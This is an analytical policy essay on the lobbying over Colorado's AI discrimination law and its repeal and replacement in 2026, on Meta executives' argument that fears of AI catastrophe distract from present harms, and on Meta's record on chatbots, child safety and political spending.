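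Colorado's lobbying register, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows how other organisations lined up:

| Registered position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Opposing | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Technology Association, Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association |
| Amending | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Salesforce, Colorado Chamber of Commerce, ACLU of Colorado |
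| Supporting | Consumer Reports |

The register helps identify outright opponents but gives little information about what the others wanted. Google and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) are both listed as "amending", though they probably wanted different amendments. Even "opposing" is ambiguous, because Colorado's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, registered as an opponent on 12 April, switched to "amending" on 4 May and was only "monitoring" the bill two days later. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's position is clearer. It registered its opposition on 24 May, a week after the bill became law, when it could oppose only the act itself and its spread to other states.

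### Were the practical objections sound?

Critics on both sides objected to the phrase "substantial factor". The Consumer Technology Association thought it so broad that it would confuse the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) thought the original bill's version was so narrow that companies could exempt themselves, since vendors almost always describe their software as an aid to a human decision-maker. An applicant who never hears about the software cannot dispute that description. The legislature mostly sided with CDT and defined the phrase to cover any output that could change the result.

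The association also called "reasonable care" vague, because what is reasonable will change as the technology does. It will, but medical standards also keep changing, and doctors still owe reasonable care. The act gave companies more certainty than doctors usually have, because following its listed steps created a presumption in their favour.

Several witnesses objected that developers cannot know what their customers will do. One submission, *Notes on SB 24-205*, gave the example of software that tells an employer how to accommodate a disabled applicant. The software helps the employer obey the law, but it also shows the cost, which may discourage the employer from hiring the applicant. A vendor with thousands of customers can't foresee every such case. The final act largely met this objection by limiting developers' duty of care to intended and contracted uses. The submission also objected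 that small firms build on large companies' models and cannot describe training data that those companies keep secret. The act did less to address this problem. It required only high-level summaries of the type of data, but a small firm might not have had enough information to write even those.

Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of Thumper AI, a Colorado start-up, said that companies often do not know the race or disability of the people their software scores, so they cannot check whether it treats groups equally. He wanted legal protection for companies that lacked this data. The act required an assessment to include only what a deployer reasonably knew or could find out. This is fair to the company, but it means that a company could report no disparity because nobody had collected the data.

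Cerkovnik also opposed the bill but cared about the harm. He called it a "de facto ban" on releasing open-source models, and he complained that its exemptions would let discriminatory résumé screening escape regulation. The final act dropped two of the four exemptions he criticised, one for software that improves on completed human work and one for software that does preparatory tasks. He also suggested that the law should presume that general-purpose language models discriminate in high-risk uses until their developers prove otherwise, which would have been stricter than anything in the act.

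The complaint about small firms was partly right. The exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees applied to deployers, so a shop that used hiring software could skip the assessments, but a start-up of the same size that sold the software had all the duties of a developer. The legislature could have addressed Perault's concern about start-ups while keeping the rest of the act.

Consumer groups replied to the wider claim that the act would hurt Colorado's economy. In TechEquity Action's *A Call to Strengthen Colorado’s AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), the group's head of AI policy, Vinhcent Le, argued that companies build better products when they have to look for bias, as carmakers did under safety standards. He called the act conservative because it required basic transparency that any responsible system should already have. His examples of harm included an insurer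 whose doctors spent less than two seconds reviewing each decision, and software that rejected Black and Hispanic renters. The comparison with cars makes the act look somewhat stronger than it was, because the act let companies choose how to measure discrimination. Le also claimed that opponents were really protecting their profits, which may be true of some, but he offered no evidence.

There was little evidence on the other side either. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, told CBS News (*Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*) that the act had a chilling effect on technology businesses and "actually ran some off", but she named none in that report. A company can leave because of a law before it takes effect, but without names nobody can check whether any did.

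### Signing and delay

Colorado's bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 7 and the House by 41 to 22. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut Senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. Shortly before the Colorado votes, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont announced that he would veto Maroney's bill. Rodriguez went ahead, even though Colorado would be the only state with such a law. He resisted calls, including from Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration, to set up a task force instead. The Attorney General's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

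Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He disliked its "complex compliance regime" and feared that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition. He asked legislators to improve the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. According to DLA Piper (2024), he also complained that the act departed from the usual practice of prohibiting discriminatory conduct by regulating "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent".

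This was a complaint about disparate impact, and it overstated how unusual the act was, since Mobley is suing Workday under the same doctrine. The act also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it relied on existing law to decide which effects were wrong. A company violated its duty of care only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a bad result alone was not a violation.

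Many technology companies first opposed Colorado's 2024 AI bill, then sought amendments, and kept seeking them after it passed. Ruthie Barko of TechNet told The Sum & Substance that most of the industry's concerns remained and that Colorado could become an island of regulation. In 2025, negotiations over a revision broke down. Six leading Democrats, including Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, then pressed the legislature for a delay (Woodruff 2026, *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*). In a special session that August, the legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026.

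In October 2025 Polis appointed the task force that his administration had wanted in 2024. It had 18 members and a format similar to one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* describes it as a group of technology companies and consumer advocates. Its meetings were not fully open to the public. In March 2026 it released a proposal to replace the act, and Polis said the proposal had unanimous support.

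### xAI and the Justice Department

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise its four claims:

- The act violated free speech by compelling companies to speak and by burdening what users could say.
- It regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
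- Its key terms were unconstitutionally vague.
- It violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

xAI had already challenged AB 2013, the California law on disclosing training data. A judge refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed. It had thus gone to court against a disclosure rule and an anti-discrimination rule within about four months.

The Justice Department asked to join the Colorado case on 24 April 2026. At the April 2024 hearing, TechNet had cited the department's civil rights lawyers as a reason for caution about new law. The Justice Department (2026) now objected that Colorado required companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact". Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, accused the state of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". President Trump had criticised the act by name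 in an executive order the previous December.

The first of the department's two arguments was that a duty to avoid unequal effects compels companies to discriminate, because they will adjust results by race or sex. This can happen. Cerkovnik had told the Colorado committee that the most effective way to make a model treat groups equally is to use data on those groups in training. But a company can also reduce unequal effects without looking at anyone's race, for instance by dropping a criterion unrelated to the job, and the act did not specify a method.

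The department also argued that the act authorised discrimination, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used only to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity. The HireVue customer that wanted to hire more women might have relied on this exception. But the exception applied only to the act's own definition. Another clause preserved all claims under other laws, so a man who was denied a job because of his sex could still have sued.

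Weiser soon agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until a court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. xAI would file that request only after Weiser had finished writing the act's detailed rules. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes a temporary court order of 27 April that blocked all enforcement. Under either account, the act was unlikely to be enforced on time.

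On 1 May Rodriguez and the president of the Senate introduced a replacement, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the repeal was probably a response to xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure. The lawsuit may explain why the bill moved so quickly, and the sponsors said repeal would make the suit moot. But the bill's content closely resembled the draft that the task force had released in March, before xAI sued. By then, two years of lobbying, Polis's long-standing dislike of the act and the December order had already done much to shape the replacement.

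### What replaced the act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
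| Impact assessments | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, the system's role; details of the system and data on request |
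| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the result |
| Liability for discrimination | Left to other laws | Developers and deployers answer according to their share of the fault |
| Enforcement | Attorney General only | Attorney General only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

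The right to human review existed before 2026, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as new. The new law defines review much better. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to that output. This addresses CDT's worry in 2024 that people would rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended. But the new law also makes review easier to refuse, because it requires review only where commercially reasonable, rather than where technically feasible. A person can almost always look at a rejected application, but an employer with 50,000 applicants can argue that doing so is not commercially reasonable.

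The liability provisions help people who sue. Mobley could pursue Workday only after persuading a federal judge that it had acted as the employers' agent. Under the new law, a developer may be liable under Colorado's discrimination statutes if a customer used its product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. Developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other. The law also provides that using automated technology is no defence, a rule a16z had proposed for federal law.

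The new law no longer requires companies to assess their systems for bias. They must keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the law. A rejected applicant will still learn that software played a role and may have a clearer right to sue its developer. But the applicant will have to show unequal effects that no one may have measured, and the Attorney General can no longer demand an assessment. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an additional staff position.

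Rodriguez defended the new law as a balance that protected consumers without being "onerous" for businesses. Woodruff reports that the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of progressive and labour groups, was "cautiously optimistic". The coalition's response is some evidence that the law was better than a complete concession to industry. It is weaker evidence that these groups preferred it to the old act, since by May 2026 the old act faced a federal lawsuit and a governor who wanted it gone.

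### Was Colorado typical?

Other states had even less success with broad laws on algorithmic discrimination. Connecticut's SB 2 failed in 2024 after Governor Lamont threatened to veto it, although BSA had urged Colorado to align its own bill with a narrower version of SB 2 released that April. Connecticut later passed SB 5, under which using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, but that rule does not help applicants find out what the software did.

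In March 2025, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI that resembled Colorado's. He argued that it would burden developers, especially small ones, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. A month later, President Trump's order against disparate impact considerably weakened the argument about existing laws.

In August 2024, California legislators narrowed AB 2930, a bill on impact assessments for automated decisions, to cover only employment. It never reached Governor Newsom. A successor, AB 1018, passed the Assembly in 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September. The public learns less when a bill fails this way than when a governor vetoes it, because legislators can drop a bill without giving a reason.

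Legislators were more willing to act on other present harms. In the same session in which it replaced the AI Act, Colorado's legislature passed bills on chatbots, AI in health care and AI in psychotherapy, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami list as awaiting the governor's signature. California strengthened its law on children's chatbots and restricted automated dismissals in the same year. The fate of Colorado's AI Act is therefore a fair guide to what happened to broad discrimination laws, but not to what happened to harm-focused rules in general.

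One reason may be that a law on children's chatbots applies to the companies that run them, while a broad discrimination law applies to every bank, hospital, landlord and large employer that buys the software it regulates. The Colorado register lists lobbyists for insurers, hospitals, airlines and mortgage lenders. Much of the opposition therefore came from businesses that had no stake in SB 1047 and had never needed to take a position on AI catastrophe.

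### Who opposed both kinds of rule?

Three organisations that opposed SB 1047 also clearly opposed a rule on automated decisions:

| Organisation | Document opposing SB 1047 | Opposition to a rule on automated decisions | Used the distraction argument against SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Its 2024 statement on the bill | Registered against Colorado's act on 7 May 2024 | No |
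| CalChamber | Veto request of September 2024 | Led the opposition to California's SB 947 in 2026 | Yes, by quoting Lofgren |
| a16z | Ramaswamy's letter of August 2024 | Perault's objections to Colorado's act in September 2025 | Yes, through Midha |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not adopt the "focus on real harms" argument. It quoted Lofgren and Khanna only on SB 1047's scope, and it registered its opposition to Colorado's act the day before the final vote in the House. Its opposition to both bills was ordinary opposition to regulation, but it did not oppose every harm-focused rule, since it supported the federal law on intimate deepfakes.

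The evidence so far suggests that CalChamber borrowed the "real harms" argument. In 2024 it repeated Lofgren's list of neglected harms, which included discrimination and the displacement of workers. Two years later it led the opposition to SB 947, the bill on automated dismissals. But SB 947 is only one bill, and it is not a general discrimination law, so a single CalChamber endorsement of a rule on biased decisions would considerably weaken this conclusion.

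a16z is the most difficult to classify, because Perault did not simply reject Colorado's act but preferred the alternative that applied the state's anti-discrimination statute explicitly to AI. If that counts as support for a harm-focused rule, the firm was consistent. But such discrimination was already illegal, and the alternative would have done little for applicants who could not detect it. Midha had asked in 2024 for regulation of "specific high-risk applications", and Colorado's act regulated exactly those. A firm that wanted such rules could have proposed changes to the act's treatment of start-ups and kept its assessments for everyone else. Perault's position is therefore closer to borrowing than to consistent use, though less clearly so than CalChamber's.

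xAI does not belong in the table, since Musk had supported SB 1047. Nor does Workday, which backed a law on its own products. Being in the AI business was thus a poor predictor of where a company stood on discrimination rules, and opposition to them did not always come from people who dismissed catastrophe.

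## What did Meta say about distraction, and what did it do about present harms?

Meta executives mostly argued that fears of AI catastrophe were unfounded or premature, or that rules against it would hurt open-source AI. Only two, Joelle Pineau and Nick Clegg, clearly used the distraction argument, both in 2023. The company's record on harms from AI is mixed. It supported a federal law against intimate deepfakes, but it also paid to elect AI-friendly state politicians and reportedly dropped its opposition to a children's safety bill as part of a deal to block state AI laws. The best-known part of its record, a settlement worth about $17 billion, concerns social media and is only indirect evidence about AI.

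### What Meta's executives said

On 13 June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Meta presented its AI research to reporters in Paris. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio had begun to warn of catastrophe, but LeCun thought they were wrong. His colleagues made related arguments over the next 15 months.

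| Date | Speaker | Statement | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | LeCun | Losing control of a superintelligence by accident is "preposterous" | Unreal |
| June 2023 | LeCun | Companies that want licences for large models want to quash open-source rivals | Open source |
| June 2023 | Pineau | Talk of existential risk "takes the oxygen out of the room" | Distraction |
| July 2023 | Clegg | Many warnings concern "models that don't currently exist" | Premature |
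| November 2023 | Clegg | Fears about AI resemble the "moral panic" over video games | Unreal |
| November 2023 | Clegg | Speculation should not crowd out "proximate challenges" | Distraction |
| June 2024 | Rob Sherman | SB 1047 puts "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" | Open source |
| September 2024 | LeCun | Many supporters of SB 1047 have a "distorted view" of AI's near future | Premature |

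*Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that LeCun, giving his reasons in Paris, was confident that people would not hand great power to a system before testing it thoroughly in simulated environments. He was predicting how every developer will behave. A legal duty to test would add little work for careful developers, and it is needed if any others would skip the testing.

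He also compared discussing AI safety in 2023 to discussing the safety of turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. Careful engineering later made jets extremely reliable. But American officials were already certifying aircraft before 1930, and regulators must still approve a jet before airlines can fly passengers in it. The comparison is a fair argument for waiting to write detailed standards, but it gives little support for leaving safety to the manufacturer.

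LeCun did not think existing models were safe. He told the reporters that large language models were hard to control and that it might be impossible to build guardrails people could not easily get around. This did not worry him much, because he expected developers to abandon such models almost completely within a few years. They have not done so, and his warning about guardrails still applies. He still thinks large language models are no path to human-level intelligence, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports from a 2026 trade fair, though he now grants that they are superhuman at translation and some coding.

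LeCun was not making the distraction argument, because several nearer dangers alarmed him no more than superintelligence did. In the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, he likened scenarios involving cyberattacks and lethal pathogens to the plots of James Bond villains. He accepted that people might use AI to spread misinformation, as they had used the printing press, but thought the benefits were so large that society might want to live with the risk. On that view, he had no reason to ask legislators to spend more time on misinformation.

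Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, did use the distraction argument. Heikkilä (2023), in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, reports that she called the debate "unhinged" and thought it left little bandwidth for current harms. Her reasoning was more precise than most:

1. A rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its cost.
2. People who worry about extinction have in effect made its cost infinite.
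3. An infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction outweighs every other harm however unlikely it is.
4. Nobody can then have a rational discussion about the other harms.

The third step is correct, and it is a problem for anyone who reasons with infinite costs. But one can argue for rules against catastrophe using finite costs. If a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths, which a legislator can compare with other harms. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million. With finite costs, Pineau's method is a reason to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and she did not offer an estimate.

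### Nick Clegg and "proximate challenges"

Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs. In July 2023, just after Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for anyone to download, he told the BBC that such models were "quite stupid" and worked like giant auto-fill tools. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, also quotes him saying they had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". Like Whittaker's claim about the evidence in 2023, this was about the models of the day. It was not a reason to oppose rules for later models, such as the hacking agents that Newsom cited in his 2026 order, which were much more autonomous than an auto-fill tool.

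Nick Clegg moved closer to the distraction argument on 1 November 2023, when the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Forrest (2023), in *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*, reports that he considered the summit worthwhile but did not want speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions to "crowd out" "proximate challenges". He wanted industry and governments to work together immediately on one such challenge, the use of generative AI to interfere with the 2024 elections. He also preferred regulating "use cases" to managing the technology itself through legislation.

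Clegg made a milder claim than Midha would the following summer. He attended the summit and objected to the balance of the discussion, but did not call the whole subject a distraction. He asked for co-operation on elections but proposed no law. At a separate event in London, he compared fears about AI to earlier panics over radio and the bicycle, and recalled predictions that automated vehicles would have replaced all truck drivers by then. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, notes that Clegg also warned against premature calls for regulation. The truck drivers are an awkward example for someone worried about present harms, because job loss to automation is one of the harms that Lofgren later accused SB 1047 of neglecting.

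The danger Clegg chose to focus on had not materialised by 2024. City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept* quotes him as saying that attempts to disrupt elections on Meta's platforms had so far not been "wildly out of the ordinary". This may mean that precautions worked. It also shows that a near-term harm can still be speculative, so dividing risks into present and future doesn't show which are well supported.

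In the same remarks, Clegg criticised regulators for using a model's size as a "crude rule of thumb", since small models built for a particular purpose might deserve more scrutiny. Newsom gave almost the same reason for vetoing SB 1047.

### The letter on SB 1047

Sherman, a Meta vice-president for policy and its deputy chief privacy officer, objected to SB 1047 on the company's behalf in a five-page letter to Senator Wiener in June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe and responsible development, but that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", placed unrealistic duties on open-source providers and would discourage small businesses. In the passages quoted there, he does not argue that lawmakers should turn to deepfakes or discrimination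 instead. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open sourcing.

The complaint about standards was partly fair, because governments and companies were still working out how to test models for dangerous abilities. But it is hard to reconcile with what Sherman's colleagues had told the press. LeCun had pointed to thorough testing as the way to keep people safe. Clegg had said "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were safer than any other open-source ones, a claim that requires some way of measuring safety. Meta could reply that Clegg meant everyday safety, such as refusing abusive requests, and that tests for mass-casualty risks were less developed. That would be a reason to develop those tests before reassuring the public.

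Meta had a clear commercial interest in the bill. Kahn thought it was no coincidence that a company that gave its models away employed a scientist who opposed licensing, and Heikkilä thought Meta was counting on openness to catch up with faster rivals. Pineau told her that sharing a technology lets a company "drive the way in which technology will then be done". Pineau also argued that openness lets outsiders find faults and hold companies accountable, which is a public benefit whether or not Meta profits. Meta also knew that openness carried risks. It had restricted its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, but somebody leaked all of it online, and two senators wrote to ask whether the company had been irresponsible.

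In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, warning of easier access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on infrastructure. Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun, speaking for himself, wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters were inexperienced, naïve about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and prone to wildly overestimating their employers' lead, VentureBeat reported. The incidents in Newsom's 2026 order, which included hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, suggest that the employees had judged the near future better than LeCun had.

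### Who spoke for the company?

Sherman's letter stated Meta's official position, and Clegg ran the department that set such positions. LeCun and Pineau ran research. They made their Paris remarks at a company event, and the remarks helped the company's case, but LeCun's views on superintelligence and language models were his own. He kept them after Meta put large language models at the centre of its products, and he still holds them as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta.

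All three executives who made the 2023 statements have left Meta. Clegg left in January 2025. Pineau left later that year and joined Cohere, whose chief executive had also called debates about extinction a distraction. LeCun left at the end of the year. French Tech Journal reports that he did so after Meta drew his research laboratory into short-term projects and discussed restricting its publications. They cannot be held responsible for what Meta lobbied for in 2026, and their statements are weak evidence of what its current managers believe.

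### Meta and harms from AI

The week before the Paris event, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that the company would put generative AI "into every single one of our products". Kahn reports that the plans included chatbots with various personalities for WhatsApp and Messenger. So Meta was about to create a new source of present harms while its executives complained that nobody was paying attention to the existing ones.

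Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. The Information reported on 18 November 2023, less than three weeks after Clegg's remarks about proximate challenges, that most of the staff would move to the generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure. The team had worked on present-harm problems, such as whether Meta trained its models on sufficiently diverse data. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work across the company. This may have been true. Safety specialists who work alongside the people building a product can sometimes change more than those in a separate department, though they may also find it harder to object to a launch. One can't conclude much from the reorganisation without knowing what the staff did afterwards.

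The chatbot guidelines are much stronger evidence. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document setting out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Two months later it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters.

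A badly behaved chatbot could be an accident, but these were written rules that several departments had reviewed, and they concerned a harm to children that no one had to speculate about. They are evidence about Meta's priorities inside the company. Whether it supported laws on such harms is a separate matter, and there the record points in several directions:

- **Deepfakes.** Meta backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law against non-consensual intimate images that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported. The law requires platforms such as Meta's to remove reported images within 48 hours, so the company accepted a real duty.
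- **Discrimination.** Meta registered in Colorado as seeking unspecified amendments to the 2024 AI Act.
- **Children's chatbots.** The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both have Meta as a member, opposed AB 1064, the stricter of California's two chatbot bills in 2025. Membership is weak evidence, because trade groups do not need every member's agreement to take a position.
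- **Frontier models.** Meta called SB 53 a "positive step" towards balanced regulation. It had fought SB 1047, which demanded much more of developers.

Meta also tried to influence who would write the next state laws. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53 and both chatbot bills, Meta announced a super PAC for that state, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In September it launched a second, the American Technology Excellence Project, to work across the country. PYMNTS quotes Meta's stated aim of supporting state candidates "who embrace AI development" and defend American technology leadership. *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the project also wanted to keep parents in charge of how their children use AI apps.

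The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports that by February 2026 Meta had four such committees and had committed $65 million, its largest political investment so far. One of the two newest committees supports Republicans and the other Democrats. The spending began in Texas and in at least four Illinois legislative races. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted more than $1.2 million from a Meta-backed committee in Texas state primaries, including the race for comptroller. By August, state races nationwide had received more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, according to Tech Oversight Project figures in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

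Meta's spending shows that it cared a great deal about state AI policy, but not which laws it wanted to stop. A candidate who "embraces AI development" might oppose frontier rules, harm-focused rules, both or neither. Meta also builds data centres in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate them, so some of the spending may have had little to do with either kind of rule.

### Children and social media

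The longer and better-known part of Meta's record on children concerns Facebook and Instagram. Both platforms use AI to decide which posts a teenager sees, but the main complaints are about addictive design and the collection of children's data. Because the record shows how Meta treats laws on injuries that its products cause, it is a reasonable guide to how the company would treat a strict law on chatbots, which raise similar questions of design and liability, but a poor guide to Meta's views on biased hiring software, which the company does not sell.

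The main federal proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Its Senate version would impose a duty of care on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use. The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but the bill failed in the House. Meta helped derail it that year and continued to oppose it after it was reintroduced in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026).

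Opposing KOSA does not by itself show indifference to children. *Statement* (2026), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says much of civil society also opposes the bill and complains that it leaves companies free to harvest data. Meta's reported terms for dropping its opposition are more informative. Reuters (2026) reviewed proposed wording that would have made online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for all claims of loss related to the safety or privacy of minors online. A source told Reuters that Meta had offered to stop opposing KOSA in exchange for this wording. At the time, thousands of young users and their families were suing Meta, and a California woman had already won a $6 million verdict against it and YouTube.

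Meta's spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, did not deny that the company had proposed the text. She said it "does not extinguish existing lawsuits" or give blanket immunity, and would replace a patchwork of state laws and lawsuits with uniform national standards. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought it would end any suit pending when it took effect. The association's members earn their living from such suits, but the phrase "all claims" supports her reading better than Otway's, at least for claims under state law. Duncan also thought the text would protect AI companies. If she is right, a family whose child had been injured by a chatbot could have lost its state-law claim through a bill that most people understood to be about social media.

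Legislators showed no sign of accepting the clause, and the office of KOSA's Republican sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, said it would never consider the clause. Meta still dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June 2026. By then the White House was negotiating to combine KOSA with two measures that Fight for the Future says Meta had lobbied for: age checks by app stores and a federal law that would override state AI laws. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Axios that Meta was fine with a duty of care if it got its "pound of flesh in return".

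Meta also asked California legislators in June 2026 to shield it from a bill with penalties of up to $1 million per child, according to a Politico report relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta tries to limit liabilities in child harm cases*.

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so $17 billion is about a month's revenue. Meta may pay less than that. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) puts the maximum at $18 billion and cites a New York Times report that about $5.3 billion of it depends on whether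 TikTok, Snap and YouTube limit teenagers' use and reach their own settlements.

The product changes may matter more than the money. Unless a parent changes the settings, teenagers would be limited to two hours a day across Meta's platforms, with no feed between midnight and 6 a.m. and no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. An outside party would test Meta's age checks every year. The deal binds only Meta and needed a court's approval. It ended the trial before a verdict, so it does not prove the states' allegations. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further legislation, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

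### Meta's reasons

Meta's consistent explanation for most of this is that it wants one national standard that also binds its competitors. On the day of the settlement, an official told reporters that legislation would have been the best answer because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". Teenagers use several platforms, and a limit on Instagram alone may send them to TikTok. The conditional payment of $5.3 billion fits this explanation, since it gives the states a reason to press Meta's rivals.

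Meta's support for age checks by app stores is similar. A parent could prove a child's age once, when setting up a phone, without handing documents to every app. These checks would also move much of the work and legal risk from Meta to Apple and Google, which is why the companies have fought over them from state to state, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Age Check Legislation* (2025) describes. A rule can help both children and Meta, so the company's interest is no reason to reject it. But knowing that a user is 14 does not make a chatbot safe for them, and safety is where the 2025 guidelines failed.

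The wish for uniform rules is harder to believe when the federal rule is weaker than the state laws it replaces, or doesn't exist. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company, and Axios lists children's online safety among the company's lobbying priorities. Meta had the means to propose a strong national law on chatbots and to ask that state protections remain until Congress passed one.

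### Does Meta fit the definition of borrowing?

LeCun opposed SB 1047 because he thought its supporters misjudged the technology, which is an ordinary reason to oppose a bill. Pineau used the distraction argument, but her silence on particular bills is weak evidence because she was a research executive. Clegg is a closer case because he used the argument while warning against premature regulation, and he had a policy department that could act on it. But when Meta opposed a specific frontier rule the next year, Sherman's letter cited missing standards, open source and small businesses rather than the distraction argument.

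As a company, Meta is therefore a weaker example of borrowing than CalChamber, which repeated the argument during the SB 1047 campaign. Meta's support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act also counts in its favour, because that law addresses a present harm from AI and imposes duties on Meta. The main evidence against Meta is its lobbying for preemption. State legislatures had passed most of the American rules on chatbots and automated decisions, and a company that wanted more attention for present harms would have had little reason to bargain those rules away. Reuters reported only that the federal bill would preempt "some" state laws, so its report doesn't show how many of these rules Meta was asking Congress to override.

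## Why did Washington turn against both AI safety and AI bias policy?

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, saw both as obstacles to American dominance in AI. It treated safety rules as a burden on developers, and rules against algorithmic discrimination as an ideology that the state was forcing on them. Its record bears on the third step of the distraction argument, that concern with catastrophe crowds out concern with present harms. If talk of catastrophe had been holding back federal action on biased software, that action might have expanded once such talk lost favour in Washington. Federal action on bias declined too, and it did not recover when frontier policy revived in 2026.

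### The end of Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered both AI safety and AI bias. According to a summary by the law firm Brownstein, it required companies to tell the government about their training plans for "dual-use foundation models", who held the finished models, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Dual-use foundation models are powerful general-purpose models that could also serve military or criminal ends. In the same order, the White House said AI had deepened discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare" and promised AI policies that advanced equity and civil rights.

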